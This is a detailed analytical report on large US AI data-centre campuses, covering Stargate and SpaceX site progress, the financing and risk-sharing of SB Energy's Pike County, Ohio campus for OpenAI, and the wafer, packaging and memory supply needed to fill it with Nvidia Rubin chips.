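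Oracle called claims of delays at Abilene inaccurate. It may have been right about the original eight buildings, since dropping an expansion doesn't slow work on them. OpenAI decided to put the expansion's capacity at other sites. Dropping the expansion reduced Stargate's plans for Abilene by 0.9 gigawatts but did not reduce the national total, because another company wanted the site within weeks. In a weaker market, a developer who lost a tenant might wait much longer for another.

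The Lordstown site is mostly SoftBank's factory with Foxconn, and the data centre planned there is small. OpenAI said in 2025 that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Milam County accounts for 1.2 gigawatts, which leaves about 0.3 for Lordstown. A February 2026 satellite image showed some cleared land at Lordstown but no large data-centre building, and the town has since banned future data centres, Epoch AI noted in April.

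### SpaceX's plans for Arizona and Texas

SpaceX announced two more campuses in November 2026, at a combined cost of more than $74 billion. The larger, near Willcox in Cochise County, Arizona, would draw up to six gigawatts. It would have nine buildings and open in four phases of 1.5 gigawatts each, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026). The plan includes a battery that could run the whole campus for about four hours. SpaceX would also pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

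Work on SpaceX's proposed $50 billion data-centre campus near Willcox could start in March 2027 if Cochise County grants a permit, which county staff have recommended (Davis, 2026, *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox*). The state regulator must also approve the power contract. The proposed site has grown from 747 to 1,351 acres (Davis, *SpaceX nearly doubles size of proposed data center campus in Cochise County*).

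Tombstone Resources applied for the permit without mentioning SpaceX. *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (De Leon, 2026) reports that SpaceX confirmed in a November letter to the county that it owns Tombstone and will build, own and operate the campus itself. SpaceX therefore doesn't need a tenant before it can raise money, and the project could skip the contracted stage.

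SpaceX's $50 billion for its six-gigawatt Arizona campus can't be the full cost. It works out at $8.3 billion per gigawatt, and the finished campus would cost about $180 billion at Epoch AI's price for facility power. Meta's figure of more than $50 billion for Hyperion can't be the full cost either. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists five gigawatts of IT capacity, which would cost $190 billion including computers. Both companies may be counting only the first phases or leaving out the chips.

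The Texas campus would occupy 444 acres near Starbase, SpaceX's launch site, and generate its own electricity. According to Giella (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*, SpaceX plans to spend $24 billion on the campus and says the project has already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. If so, the Texas campus is further along than the Arizona one, despite its smaller budget.

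### How much is running

The campuses in the table have about 34 gigawatts planned, of which 4.8, or 14%, are running. Pike County and Cochise County make up 14 of the planned gigawatts, and neither has data-centre buildings under construction. Without them, the share running rises to 24%. It rises to 28% if we also use Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 gigawatts for Hyperion instead of Meta's figure of five.

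At least half a gigawatt of the running total is counted because Epoch AI expected buildings to have opened by now, including the last two at Abilene and the newest parts of New Carlisle and Prometheus. The figures also show capacity, and data centres typically use only 60 to 80% of it on average because of idle time and maintenance.

Even so, the power running at the six campuses now operating has more than quadrupled in a year, from about 1.1 gigawatts at the start of December 2025, according to Epoch AI's timelines. These campuses now have about 30% of the IT power at the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

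On the estimated dates, additions at these campuses would slow to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2027 and then rise to more than nine in 2028, excluding Pike County. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives separate dates for ten buildings, based on construction filings plus six months for installation and testing, but for most other Stargate sites the analysts have only one date for the whole campus. Some buildings at those sites will surely open sooner, so the actual additions will probably be spread more evenly.

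That date is 31 December 2028 for four Stargate sites and the first part of Hyperion, which together total 5.6 gigawatts. It is often a cautious guess. For Doña Ana County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to the end-of-2027 date in a stormwater permit, because no building had a finished roof in June 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* allows for a one-year extension of the utility's deadline to supply full power. For Milam County, Epoch AI starts with the two to two and a half years that earlier projects took to reach a gigawatt, then adds a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. Port Washington's date comes from an environmental filing, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, and the site's first two buildings were about half roofed in July.

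## Who pays for the ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio, and who loses if it fails?

The Pike County campus is the largest in the table. It has a tenant, a chip supplier and a guarantor, but no building foundations. *Route 23, Ohio* (2026), a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter article on the developer's filings, reports that satellite images from 27 October to 10 November 2026 show only cleared ground near the sites of the first two buildings.

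SB Energy is to pay for the buildings, mostly with borrowed money, while OpenAI pays rent and arranges for the chips. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would cover much of the loss on the first half of the campus. SB Energy's shareholders and lenders would bear most other losses on the buildings, including any that came before a building opened.

### The site and the lease

SB Energy calls the campus PORTS-Pike, after the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium there until 2001. The Department of Energy is leasing part of the old plant's land to an SB Energy affiliate, and SB Energy has agreed to help fund the clean-up. The first phase was to take up 189 acres of this federal land, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). Most of the campus would stand on private land next door.

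The old plant also left behind a strong grid connection. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy wrote in its prospectus that the local transmission lines have spare capacity partly because the plant closed. That is why the first 800 megawatts can open largely without new power plants.

OpenAI's lease covers 8,024 megawatts of IT power, with phases opening from 2028 to 2032. If SB Energy divides this evenly among seventeen buildings, each will have about 472 megawatts, more than four times as much as a building at Abilene. The first phase would then need only two buildings. Crews at Abilene had two buildings working about a year after they started work above ground, so 2028 is achievable in Ohio if the foundations go in soon. However, nobody has yet opened an AI building this large.

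Both companies have ways to end a 20-year lease before the building opens. OpenAI has termination rights tied to construction milestones, and SB Energy can end a lease if the guarantee it requires doesn't arrive on time.

### The bill

SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion over about six years, $173 billion of it on data centres, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. Ohio accounts for 8.0 of the 8.8 gigawatts this money is meant to build, so its share is about $157 billion. That is nearly $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $12 billion Epoch AI allows for land, buildings and utility works. SB Energy's figure covers everything up to and including the racks, which may explain some of the difference.

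According to the same summary, SB Energy leaves servers and processors to its customers. OpenAI must therefore buy them or find a partner to buy them, as it did with Oracle at Abilene.

| Part of the project | Likely cost | Who is to pay | State of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings | About $157 billion | SB Energy, through loans and share sales | SB Energy plans to borrow building by building |
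| Servers and chips | $208–376 billion | OpenAI or a partner | No named buyer |
| Gas plants | $33 billion | Japan, through a joint vehicle with the US government | Not financed |
| Transmission lines | $4 billion | SB Energy | Promised, with the lines still under review |

These figures total about $400 billion to $570 billion, roughly $60 billion more than the estimate based on Epoch AI's price for buildings. Some of the racks may be counted in both of the first two rows, which would make the total slightly too high.

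SB Energy is small relative to the cost of the campus. It began in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and had 223 employees when it filed for its share sale, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned $177 million, nearly all from solar power and batteries. At the end of September it had about $1 billion in unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt.

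The share sale will do little to change this. SB Energy filed for it on 1 September and was reportedly hoping to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, which would cover two or three months of the planned spending. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the sale might slip into 2027. SB Energy amended its filing on 19 November but still had not set a price.

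Nvidia has agreed to invest $3 billion around the sale. It has already paid $1.5 billion for shares at a 10% discount to the eventual offer price. It will buy another $1.5 billion of shares at the full price, but that agreement lapses on 15 May 2027 if the purchase hasn't closed. So SB Energy can wait a few months for a better market, but a longer delay could cost it half of Nvidia's money.

A loan for the first building would be much stronger evidence of progress than the share sale. The public might learn of the loan quickly, because SB Energy's first $100 million payment to Pike County would be due within 30 days of it.

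### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Lenders are being asked to finance buildings that will take decades to pay for themselves, with a young company as the only tenant. Nvidia's residual value guarantee is meant to reassure them. It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia's payments cannot exceed $105 billion in total. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* and Cape Fear Advisors both describe the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

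1. SB Energy finishes a building and OpenAI's lease on it begins. The guarantee for that building starts at this point, and the amount it covers declines over 20 years.
2. OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or it misses a payment and fails to make it good.
3. Nvidia can take over the lease, help to find a new tenant or help to sell the building.
4. If the new lease or sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference.
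5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If Nvidia's limit were spread evenly over the roughly nine buildings that make up 4.25 gigawatts, each would start with a guaranteed value of nearly $12 billion. If OpenAI defaulted and a new tenant signed a $7 billion lease for one building, Nvidia would pay a little under $5 billion. It could then claim that sum from OpenAI, though the claim might not be worth much if OpenAI were insolvent.

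The guarantee of up to $105 billion exceeds the cost of building 4.25 gigawatts, which would be about $83 billion at SB Energy's prices. It could therefore repay the whole construction cost even if the buildings turned out to be worthless, so lenders to this part of the campus would be well protected once the leases had begun.

SB Energy's shareholders would have less protection, because they are counting on the rent. The company's $430 billion backlog works out at about $49 billion per gigawatt, so the rent on the guaranteed 4.25 gigawatts would total roughly $207 billion over the life of the leases, about twice the limit on Nvidia's guarantee. SB Energy owns the buildings, so any shortfall beyond what Nvidia pays would presumably reduce its shareholders' returns first and affect its lenders only if the shareholders' money ran out.

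### What the guarantee leaves out

The larger gap in the guarantee is that it starts only when a lease begins, so it doesn't cover a half-finished building. If construction stalled or the power arrived years late, OpenAI would owe no rent and could have grounds to leave, while SB Energy would still owe its lenders.

Nvidia's guarantee also does not yet cover the other 3.78 gigawatts, or 47% of the campus. Nvidia has an option to guarantee that part too. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Few companies could offer a guarantee of this size, and most of those that could, such as Microsoft and Google, compete with OpenAI. Nvidia's decision will therefore be a good indication of whether the rest of the campus gets built.

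The guarantee doesn't cover the chips either. They cost more than the buildings and lose value much faster, so whoever buys them could lose more than SB Energy would if OpenAI failed. A lender might accept the chips as collateral, but they would be worth least in the kind of slump that would cause a default.

Pike County would have some protection. Under the draft terms, SB Energy would pay $120 million by September 2029 even if no building was running. The rest of the promised $1.5 billion would come from payments of about $5.4 million a year for each building over 15 years. If construction stopped after two buildings, the county and its schools would receive about $282 million instead of $1.5 billion.

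Ohio's electricity customers are relying on SB Energy's promise to pay for the transmission lines. The Department of Energy (2026) also expects a special tariff to make the project pay for its power infrastructure even if it doesn't use the electricity. That protects other customers for as long as SB Energy can pay. If the company went bankrupt after AEP Ohio had built the lines, regulators would have to decide who covered the remaining cost.

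### The gas plants

Most of the campus can't run without new power plants that SB Energy does not control. Money from Japan's trade deal with the United States would fund the planned 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. The US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender, would jointly own the vehicle behind the plants. A SoftBank affiliate would operate the plants.

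In March, the Department of Energy described the Japanese funding as part of an agreement already announced. SB Energy was far more cautious in its filing, where it had to warn investors about risks. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company wrote that the money depends on "political and budgetary processes" and that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building, owning or operating the plants. This doesn't rule out an agreement between the governments and another part of SoftBank.

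In its November filing, SB Energy no longer described the plants as not yet contracted. Someone may have signed a contract since September, but SB Energy did not report one, and the plants still had no financing.

The supply of turbines, which have long waiting lists, is also in some doubt. On 10 November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to give up reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy said it still had access to turbine reservations that fit its schedule. The two could be consistent if the equipment SoftBank gave up was intended for other projects.

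Portsmouth Gas DevCo, the company applying to build gas plants at the site, has split the work into smaller projects. It has submitted a full application to the Ohio Power Siting Board only for a 1.77-gigawatt plant. The board's staff were due to report on that application on 5 December. The board will hold a public hearing at Piketon High School on 10 December, according to WCHI's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026), and another hearing on 6 January. The developer hopes to start construction in the first quarter of 2027 and produce the first power in the third quarter of 2028.

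A five-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November. A third plant, of about 3.5 gigawatts, appeared only in a filing with PJM, the regional grid operator. Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline by 12 November. The main transmission line was further along because the parties to its case had filed a settlement, but the settlement's conditions include a study by PJM.

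If ten gigawatts of generation can support eight gigawatts of IT power, the 1.77-gigawatt plant could support about 1.4. With the first 800 megawatts from the existing grid, the total would be 2.2 gigawatts, just over a quarter of OpenAI's lease. The rest depends on plants for which nobody has yet filed a full application. PJM, the regional grid operator, is unlikely to fill the gap because its grid is already short of capacity (Latitude Media, 2026).

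The losses would be greater if the campus were built without the gas plants than the other way around. The plants could still sell their electricity to the grid, which needs it, but the campus would have far less use without them, and Nvidia's guarantee would not cover buildings that were waiting for power. SB Energy therefore has good reason not to build the campus much faster than the plants are built.

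### Is the money going in circles?

Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow money to build a data center for OpenAI, which fills it with chips that only Nvidia may supply. Critics call arrangements like this circular finance, in which a supplier gives money or credit to its own customers. The supplier's sales then look stronger than they would if customers had to find their own backing.

Like Nvidia, OpenAI and SoftBank have several roles. In January 2026 they together invested $1 billion in SB Energy, which agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it has a stake in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI.

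OpenAI also has warrants in SB Energy, rights to acquire its shares on set terms, which SB Energy granted in return for OpenAI's lease in Milam County, Texas. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), and SB Energy will record their cost as a reduction in rent. At the average rent in SB Energy's backlog, the Texas lease is worth about $37 billion, so the warrants amounted to a discount of about 10% when SB Energy issued them. OpenAI's leases also make SB Energy more valuable, which raises the value of the warrants.

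Suppliers have lost money before by financing their customers. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment, lent heavily to young network companies so they could buy its products. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost the loans and the future sales.

Nvidia argues that AI developers lack credit history rather than customers, and the sums in Ohio partly support this. Nvidia's $3 billion for SB Energy is small next to the $150 billion or more it expects from each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 gigawatts. Even with the $30 billion it agreed to invest in OpenAI in early 2026, its cash would cover only about a fifth of one generation of chips. OpenAI has to raise the rest from its own customers and other investors.

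Nvidia could also afford to pay. It earned about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, more than the guarantee's limit. Unlike Lucent, it pays nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI defaults.

The claim that Nvidia is simply buying its own chips is too strong. The better objection is that its guarantee would cost the most when it was least able to pay. If OpenAI failed because a rival had beaten it, the rival would need computing power and might well take over the buildings, much as Microsoft took the Abilene expansion within weeks, and Nvidia would pay little. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, there would be few new tenants, the buildings would sell for little, and Nvidia's own chip sales would be falling too.

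Nvidia's exclusive supply right could make this slightly worse. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so they would be less interested in a site that accepted only Nvidia's. Nvidia might waive the right after a default to reduce the amount it had to pay, but it would give up some of the sales that made the guarantee worthwhile.

### Can OpenAI pay the rent?

OpenAI has not published the rent, but SB Energy's $430 billion backlog allows a rough estimate. Spread over 20 years and 8.8 gigawatts, the backlog averages about $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, the full Ohio campus would cost OpenAI around $19.5 billion a year. Payments could be lower at first and rise later, and the total may include services as well as rent.

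OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in 2025, to more than $20 billion by the end of the year, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Rent on the finished campus would have taken nearly all of that. But the rent will come due in stages. The first 800 megawatts would cost about $2 billion a year from 2028, which a company of that size could easily afford as long as investors keep covering its losses.

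Chips would cost more than rent. If OpenAI or a partner replaced them every five years, eight gigawatts of computers would cost $42 billion to $75 billion a year at the prices in the table. Rent would bring the total to $61 billion to $95 billion a year, before electricity.

OpenAI also has nearly seven gigawatts of Stargate capacity to pay for elsewhere, so it could hardly spend more than about a third of its revenue on Ohio. At that share, it would need annual revenue of $185 billion to $285 billion by the time the campus was full. Reaching that from $20 billion at the end of 2025 would require growth of about 37% to 46% a year until the end of 2032. OpenAI has grown much faster than that so far, but very few companies have sustained such growth for seven years at this scale.

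OpenAI wrote in its lease announcement that it would pay with revenue, cash flow and capital raised from investors, not just sales. SB Energy warned its own investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI", and lenders wanted a third company's guarantee before they would finance a 20-year lease. This suggests that the people closest to the deal see a real chance that OpenAI will fail to pay, and that the later phases will depend on how fast its revenue grows between now and about 2030.

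## How many chips does a ten-gigawatt campus need?

OpenAI would need about 2.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, to fill the Pike County campus once. The number could range from 1.8 million to 2.8 million, depending on how much power each chip and the equipment around it draw. Filling the campus would take roughly a fifth of a year's output of the scarcest components at 2026 production rates. The campus would then need new chips every few years until the lease ends.

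### From a design to a rack

Nvidia designs the chip. Its main rivals are AMD, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, with help from specialists such as Broadcom and Marvell. The finished design is a set of patterns, one for each layer of the circuit.

TSMC then builds those layers on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. Machines deposit and remove material in thousands of steps, and lithography machines shine light through a stencil called a mask to mark where each pattern goes. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 masks. About 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each.

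An EUV machine exposes a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die, the piece of silicon that holds one circuit. To exceed that limit, Nvidia puts two dies of about that size in each Rubin chip. TSMC makes both on its N3P process, a version of its 3-nanometre node, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Testing a finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks.

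Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack thin memory dies so the processor can read from many of them at once. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base called an interposer, which contains the wiring between them. Keeping them close speeds up data transfer, which slows with distance. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a die, about one terabyte a second between chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. TSMC controls nearly all the capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging method, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage is expensive because it ruins the dies and memory along with the package.

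Server makers such as Foxconn and Supermicro put 72 finished chips into a rack, with 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and the switches that connect them. Workers can assemble a Rubin rack in about two hours, down from two days, according to Hashrate Index, so this step is unlikely to cause delays. Nvidia lists the racks as in full production.

### From gigawatts to chips

A campus's IT power sets the number of chips it can run:

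chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the rack and network

OpenAI's lease covers about eight gigawatts of IT power. According to Hashrate Index, a Rubin rack draws about 190 kilowatts in its low-power setting and 230 at full power, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for the network between racks raises the range to 3.0 to 3.6 kilowatts per chip.

Two companies' plans give a more direct estimate. NVIDIA expects about 1.5 million chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard five-megawatt block of 1,152 chips.

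| Basis of the estimate | Power per chip | Chips in 8 GW | Chips in 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's plan for Ohio | 2.8 kW | 2.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Rack at low power, plus network | 3.0 kW | 2.7 million | 3.3 million |
| Rack at full power, plus network | 3.6 kW | 2.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Supermicro's five-megawatt block | 4.3 kW | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |

The two middle rows are the most plausible. Supermicro's racks account for only 3.6 of the five megawatts, so the rest probably includes some cooling, which isn't IT power. But Nvidia's plan allows slightly less power than a rack and its network should need, even at the low setting. The midpoint of the middle rows is about 2.4 million chips.

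Nvidia has given a much higher figure before. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI for at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that this meant four to five million GPUs, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs*. That is only 2.0 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

Huang's figure fits Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. A Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. Including the network, that is 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, ten gigawatts could run 5.3 million chips, or about four million if that power also had to cover cooling.

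Huang may instead have been counting dies. Lockwood notes that Nvidia said in 2025 it would start to count each large die in a Rubin chip as a GPU, which doubles the total for the same number of chips. Nvidia has since gone back to counting whole chips. But ten gigawatts of Rubin chips would contain 5.5 to 6.6 million dies, more than Huang said, so Blackwell is the better explanation.

*OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan* reports that Nvidia shipped about four to five million GPUs in 2025, twice its 2024 total. Filling the Pike County campus would therefore take about half as many chips as Nvidia shipped in 2025.

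### From chips to wafers

The next calculation depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of them work:

wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

A simple grid fits 64 rectangles of 26 by 33 millimetres on a wafer, leaving a three-millimetre rim unused. Epoch AI puts the yield, the share of dies that pass testing, at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, and it is lower for larger dies. If 70% work and packaging failures ruin another 5%, one wafer supplies about 21 finished chips, and 2.4 million chips need about 113,000 wafers. The lowest and highest estimates of chip count and yield give a range of 70,000 to 190,000 wafers.

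These wafers cover only the GPUs. The CPUs, the switches and much of the networking equipment in a Rubin system also use TSMC's 3-nanometre node (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At that rate, eight gigawatts would need 440,000, 48,000 and nearly 1.4 million respectively.

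The gap between 113,000 and 440,000 is hard to explain. For the supporting chips to account for it, they would have to use three times as much 3-nanometre silicon as the GPUs. That seems too much, so Patel may be assuming much poorer yields. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about six Rubin chips per wafer, which agrees with Patel's estimate, but Chiam and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, as Patel does.

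Patel's number seems high given wafer prices. Epoch AI assumes a 3-nanometre wafer costs about $20,000, so 55,000 of them would cost $1.1 billion. Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, expected TSMC to receive that much per gigawatt in total, which would leave nothing for packaging. But he may have been pricing an earlier generation. The comparison below uses 440,000 wafers because that figure covers the whole system, but it is best read as an upper estimate.

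### One campus against a year's output

The table compares what the campuses need with production at 2026 rates. "All campuses" means the roughly 29 gigawatts that the largest American campuses have planned but not yet switched on. The figures for every campus are based on Rubin chips, although some campuses will use Google's or Amazon's chips, and most will open late enough to use something newer than Rubin.

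| Component | Pike County, 8 GW | All campuses, 29 GW | A year's output | Pike County's share | All campuses' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 440,000 | 1.6 million | 2.0 million | 22% | 80% |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 210,000 | 760,000 | 1.0 million | 21% | 75% |
| HBM | 0.7 billion GB | 2.5 billion GB | 4.4 billion GB | 16% | 57% |
| All DRAM, including HBM | 2.5 billion GB | 9.0 billion GB | 49 billion GB | 5% | 18% |

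The wafer output figure comes from TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026), which reported 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. Output has probably grown since. TSMC's 3nm revenue rose about 28% in the third quarter, based on the results in Zhang (2026), *台积电法说会*, although higher prices may explain part of the increase.

Epoch AI expects CoWoS packaging capacity to grow from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026. A Rubin package covers about four times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell, according to Notebookcheck. Only about a dozen Rubin packages fit on a packaging wafer.

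The memory totals are estimates based on figures from Chiam and colleagues, who calculated that a 25% cut in consumer electronics shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. That is about 7% of the year's demand for DRAM and nearly 80% of its demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dividing 27.7 billion gigabits by each percentage gives the two totals.

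Pike County's buildings are due to open over five years, which makes its demand for chips more manageable. It would need about 88,000 3-nanometre wafers a year, or 4% of output at the 2026 rate. Even in 2028, when around ten gigawatts are estimated to open at the largest American campuses, those campuses would need 550,000 wafers, a little over a quarter of that output.

So TSMC could supply these campuses if it had few other customers, but it also has to make chips for other data centres, phones and laptops. OpenAI alone has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, or 16 if Nvidia extends its guarantee to all of Pike County. Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. At Patel's rate, that would take 2.9 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, nearly one and a half times the current output.

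### Which component runs short first

The main constraint on AI chip supply has changed several times. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using 98 to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC expanded quickly, and their share fell to 84% by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the four companies' share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two thirds to 97%. Advanced wafers were much less of a constraint, because the four companies used only about 12% of them in 2025.

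Wafers also became scarce in 2026, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their newest chips to the 3-nanometre node at about the same time and TSMC had not built enough capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of the node's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and ordinary processors. Pike County's 440,000 wafers would be 37% of a year's supply for AI, assuming AI gets 60% of the output. That is a larger share than the project would need of packaging or HBM.

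Chiam and colleagues also thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but later evidence suggests it was not. In April TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the shortage had persisted and spread to packaging equipment and materials. In July C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Wei had no obvious reason to exaggerate a shortage that was sending customers to Intel's competing packaging method. On the same call he described the gap between demand and supply at 3 nanometres and below as very big.

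Nvidia also seems to have redesigned Rubin Ultra, a GPU due in 2027, because of packaging constraints. It had planned to use four large dies and sixteen memory stacks. It cut this to two dies and eight stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that TSMC's planned wafer volumes had not changed, which suggests that Nvidia still wants as much silicon but in smaller packages.

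Wafers are still a harder limit than packaging. Packaging is simpler than making chips, and customers can send some of it to Amkor, ASE or Intel. They have far fewer alternatives for 3-nanometre wafers, and a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC also plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, so the two shortages will tend to occur at the same time. ASML's EUV machines could be the next limit. By Patel's figures, making eight gigawatts of Rubin chips would occupy about 28 of the 250 to 300 existing machines for a year.

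### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory is a smaller problem for Pike County, as the table shows, but it has become the most expensive part of the chip. High-bandwidth memory made up $31.5 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four big designers spent on chip components in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Logic wafers cost them only $7 billion.

The shortage comes partly from how much silicon HBM uses, because wafers used for HBM can't be used for memory in computers and phones. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with HBM4, the generation in Rubin. HBM therefore uses roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers, even though it makes up only about 9% of the bits of DRAM that customers want in 2026.

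AI systems also need a lot of ordinary memory. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of standard memory for its CPUs, three times as much per CPU as in the previous generation. Pike County's racks would hold DRAM equal to about 5% of the world's 2026 output.

Memory makers would normally respond to high demand by making more HBM, since it used to be their most profitable product. But the price of ordinary DRAM has risen so far that its profit margins now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Chip designers will probably have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to persuade suppliers to make it.

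Weaker sales of phones and laptops will free only a little memory for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15% as memory prices push up the cost of devices. A 10% fall would free about 3% of DRAM supply. The gain for AI chips would be smaller still, because a wafer moved from ordinary memory to HBM yields only a third or a quarter as many bits.

### Replacing the chips

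Limited power is the main reason to replace a campus's chips long before its buildings wear out. When its electricity supply is fixed, a campus can do more computing only by using power more efficiently, as newer chips do. Epoch AI projects that the Milam County campus will have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, while Abilene has about a million on nearly the same power. Replacing Abilene's chips with the newer generation would more than double its computing capacity without new power lines.

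Nvidia is counting on several such upgrades in Ohio. A 20-year lease covers four generations of chips if each lasts five years, or about three if each lasts seven. Four generations would take nearly 1.8 million wafers at Patel's rate, although later chips will use newer nodes and may need more or less silicon per watt.

The current chip shortage may lead operators to keep older chips longer. Rental prices have been rising even for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, according to Chiam and colleagues. While old chips still earn good money and new ones are scarce, an operator does better by putting new chips in an empty building than by replacing working ones. That would change if supply caught up with demand, or if a campus ran out of power for more buildings.

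If chips last five years, Pike County's demand for them would hardly vary. OpenAI would install about 1.6 gigawatts of chips a year from 2028 to 2032, then start replacing the oldest at the same rate in 2033. On the same assumption, replacing the chips at all the largest American campuses, which total 34 gigawatts, would take about 370,000 wafers a year. That is nearly a fifth of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at the 2026 rate, not counting chips for new buildings.

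## How fast can chip production grow, and how much of it in the United States?

TSMC is building fabs faster than ever, but it expects chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. Most of the new fabs will be in Taiwan. Only one of its Arizona fabs was running in December 2026, and it uses a process a generation too old for Nvidia's Rubin. The next Arizona fab will use the 3-nanometre process that Rubin requires and is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027.

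### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC's planners estimate demand by adding up what customers such as Nvidia and Apple expect to need, and by making their own forecast for the whole market. They also talk to their customers' customers, mostly the cloud companies that buy the finished chips. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the factories and reach high volume. For A14, the node after N2, TSMC puts the time at five to seven years.

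The planners can't simply add up customers' forecasts. Wei said he believes each customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI developers each sincerely expect to win half the market and order chips to match, their combined orders will be 50% too high.

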